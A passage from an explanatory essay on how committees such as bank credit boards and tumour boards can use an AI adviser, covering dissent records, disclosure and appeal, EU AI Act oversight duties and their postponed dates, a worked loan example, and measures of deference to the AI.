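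Short reasons can easily become a formula such as "agrees with the AI's analysis". A better form would ask each member for one fact they checked outside the AI's text and for what would have changed their mind. Members who wrote their reasons before hearing the AI have already done most of this work and need to add only a line on why they kept or changed their view. The line has to be compulsory in both cases, because a choice that needs no explanation would again be the easier one.

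### Dissent, disclosure and appeal

Dissenters should write their own entry in the minutes. The chair may add a reply but not edit the entry, so "the forecast depends on one customer" can't become "members discussed the risks". The bank must also protect members whose objections turn out to be wrong, for example by barring their managers from using honest dissent against them when deciding pay or promotion. If it protected members only when they proved right, they would object only when they were nearly certain.

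A member might abuse this protection by recording doubts only to avoid blame later. The committee can discourage that by entering an objection in the minutes only if the member raised it before the vote, when colleagues could still respond.

The people affected by a decision need to know how the AI contributed to it, not just that the committee "used AI". A patient should learn whether the AI recommended a different treatment that the doctors also considered reasonable. A loan applicant should learn which facts the AI relied on, since one of them may be wrong. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations must enable people to challenge a decision. A general description of how the model works would not meet that standard.

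A right to contest a decision does little for an applicant if the same committee rereads the same recommendation. The reviewers should have taken no part in the decision, and they should look at the applicant's new evidence and form a view before they see what the AI recommended. A second opinion at another hospital can give a patient much the same protection.

The committee also needs to decide who may change or suspend the AI. The chair should be able to suspend it immediately, but must report the reason to the directors, because a chair might be tempted to silence an AI that keeps objecting. Staff outside the lending department should handle changes to its instructions. They should tell the committee about every change, including a new version of the model, because the old version's record may not be a good guide to the new one.

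### Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, turns some of these choices into legal duties when a system counts as *high-risk*. Article 14 mainly concerns *providers*, the organisations that develop a system or have it developed and supply it under their own name. The official text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

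- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it goes wrong;
- remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop the system safely.

Knowing about automation bias does not make anyone immune to it. The provider also cannot control some of its likely causes on a committee, such as a chair who allows three minutes per case.

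Article 14 also doesn't address the possibility that several overseers can all copy the same AI. Its closest rule covers systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. An organisation using such a system may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control. A committee could adopt the same rule for any claim by its AI that would decide a case.

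The European Commission's *Article 26* requires *deployers*, the organisations that use a system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A bank would therefore do better to name particular members than to say that "the committee" oversees the AI. The junior member in the Korean experiment, whose bonus depended on the seniors, for example, would lack the authority.

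Deployers must also monitor the system, and suspend it if they have reason to think using it as instructed may create certain risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Banks meet this monitoring duty by following the financial rules on internal governance. Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. A tumour board's patient may relapse two years after the recommendation, so a hospital would be wise to keep the logs longer.

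None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both articles without changing their wording. For the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and consumer credit, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products covered by the other EU safety laws listed in Annex I, the date is 2 August 2028.

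According to the regulation, the delay occurred because technical standards and national authorities were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then.

If a provider put a system on the market before the relevant date, the Act's high-risk rules apply only once somebody significantly changes its design. A private bank could therefore keep an old credit system outside the rules by leaving its design unchanged, which gives the bank a reason to delay improvements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody changes them.

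### Which committees the duties reach

What matters is the purpose for which the provider intends the system, and whether people make the final decision is irrelevant to that. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that a provider cannot avoid the high-risk category simply by requiring human involvement. The likely position of the committees discussed here is:

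| Committee and use of AI | Likely position | Duties start |
|---|---|---|
| Credit committee assessing individuals | High-risk under Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Credit committee assessing only companies | Not high-risk | – |
| Hiring panel assessing candidates | High-risk under Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Tumour board using AI that is a medical device needing outside assessment | High-risk under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
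| Investment committee, peer review panel, most board decisions | Not on the list | – |

The furniture loan falls outside the duties because the borrower is a company, and it would still fall outside them if the owner personally backed the loan. A carpenter trading under their own name is a harder case. The draft treats sole traders as natural persons, but a system that uses only their business data does not count as evaluating a natural person.

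Limiting an AI to an advisory role does not easily exempt it from being classified as high-risk. The Act exempts systems that only prepare for an assessment, for example by finding the relevant rules, but the European Commission considers a specific recommendation on a case too influential to qualify. The Act also exempts some systems that check finished human work. But no exemption applies to a system that profiles people, which includes evaluating their economic situation. An AI that assesses individual borrowers would therefore probably be high-risk even if it gave its view after the human members had given theirs.

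The guidelines also treat linked systems as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision. A bank may reduce shared errors by buying separate systems to draft and advise, but this does not reduce its legal duties.

The guidelines are not binding, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that national authorities are expected to follow them. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reports that the final version is due by the end of 2026.

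The EU AI Act will give loan applicants more information about AI-assisted decisions than it gives cancer patients. Article 26 requires deployers to tell people when an Annex III system helps to make decisions about them, but not when the system is a medical device under Annex I. The right to an explanation in Article 86 also covers only Annex III systems. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, people can ask about the AI's role in a decision that significantly affects them and about the decision's main elements.

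Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026 because the Omnibus did not postpone it. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the right before then. Data protection law is already in force, including the limits on automated decisions that the Court of Justice applied in the SCHUFA case.

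### The furniture loan from papers to minutes

In one version of the furniture loan, the trade specialist has retired and an AI has the fifth seat as an adviser. The bank follows the same procedure for every loan, whether or not the AI Act requires it.

A week before the meeting, the analyst drafts the memorandum with help from an AI system. The AI member, which runs on a different model, then reviews the file and returns questions but no recommendation. It asks how much the largest customers buy, whether any key staff are leaving, and how much the bank has already lent to furniture makers. The chair names the risk manager as the owner of the decision.

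Two days before the meeting, each member sends the secretary a form with a view, a confidence rating, the main reason, and any relevant fact missing from the file. All four favour approval, but the forms contain three facts that might otherwise have stayed private: the head of production is leaving, one customer buys 40% of the output, and the bank is heavily exposed to furniture makers. The bank told members beforehand that colleagues would see who had supplied each fact.

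The meeting starts with these facts, before anyone states a preference. The members now have three reasons to lend and three not to. In a provisional vote, all four still approve because the big customer has been loyal for years.

The secretary waits until then to read out the AI's opinion, which may not exceed 150 words. In the earlier version the AI recommended approval, but suppose this time it is the only member to object. It cites a trade magazine's report that the big customer is trying out a cheaper supplier, which is the fact the retired specialist would have known.

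The AI cannot block the loan, but under the bank's rules an objection postpones the vote for up to two working days if it rests on a fact that members can check and at least one member would change their vote if that fact proved true. If the AI had only warned of "weakness in the sector", the risk manager would have written a short reply and the vote would have gone ahead.

The risk manager gets the furniture maker's permission to call the customer, who confirms the report and expects to move half of its orders. The analyst works out that sales would fall by 20%. The firm would then have €200,000 a year to meet loan payments of €400,000. The chair, the analyst and the risk manager vote to refuse. The lender still votes to approve, arguing that the firm can find new customers.

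The minutes contain the members' first views, the facts they added, the AI's questions and objection, the result of the call, and the final vote. Each member gives a reason for keeping or changing their view, and the lender writes the dissent personally. The secretary saves the AI's version, instructions and input with the file. The bank tells the firm that an AI advised the committee, gives the main reasons for the refusal, and explains how to ask for a review by people who were not at the meeting.

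If the customer had said that the trial was over, the four members would probably have approved the loan. The minutes would have recorded this override, including the call, on the same form. If a fire later ruined the firm, an auditor could see that the members had investigated the AI's objection and that the objection had nothing to do with the loss.

Such a check, if it costs €500 in staff time, is worthwhile when it has more than a 1-in-1,800 chance of preventing a default that would cost €900,000. But delays can drive away good borrowers, and members will stop taking the AI's objections seriously if most are false alarms. The committee therefore needs to track how many of the objections are false alarms.

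### What the committee should measure

The forms and minutes provide most of the data for four measures:

| Measure | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Changed views | The share of written views differing from the AI's that members changed to match it |
| Right changes | Changes from a wrong view to a right one, compared with changes from right to wrong |
| Dissent | Votes against the result, and doubts on the forms that nobody raised at the meeting |
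| Overrides | Decisions against the AI, separated into approvals and refusals, and the share that were right |

Members also change each other's minds. To separate this from the AI's influence, a bank could withhold the AI's opinion until after the vote in a random fifth of cases. Suppose members move to the AI's view in 10% of the cases where they initially differed from it when its opinion is withheld, and in 30% when they hear it before voting. The AI probably accounts for the 20-point difference. A tumour board could do this only if it read the AI's opinion before treatment began and could still change its recommendation.

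Finding out which changes were right is harder, especially for loans. The committee can practise on the old loan files that the bank uses to test the AI. A hospital can ask outside specialists to judge the first and final recommendations without telling them which is which.

Even if most changes of view are right, the majority's decisions may be getting worse, as they did in the calculations with Condorcet's theorem. The committee should therefore also compare its final decisions with those it would have reached by majority vote on the written first views. If the first views would have been right more often, hearing the AI or discussing the case is making decisions worse. The cases in which the bank held back the AI's opinion can help to show which.

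Dissent can fall for several reasons. If members' first views differ as much as before but their final votes differ less, they may be persuading each other with good arguments or giving in too easily. If their first views have also become more alike, members may be privately consulting the same model before they fill in the form. The bank can ask them whether they do, preferably without punishing honest answers.

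The override rate is informative only alongside the AI's error rate. If the AI is wrong in 15% of cases and the committee overrides it in 2%, the committee must be accepting the AI's mistakes in at least 13% of cases. But even if the committee overrode it in 15% of cases, those might not be the cases the AI got wrong. Small samples make this hard to judge. If 12 of a year's 20 overrides turn out to be right, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 36% to 81%, so the committee couldn't tell whether its overrides were right more than half the time.

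The bank should not set a target for any of these rates either. Members could easily meet a target for overrides by rejecting the AI's advice on small loans where it hardly matters, and they could meet a target for dissent by voting against loans they expect to pass.
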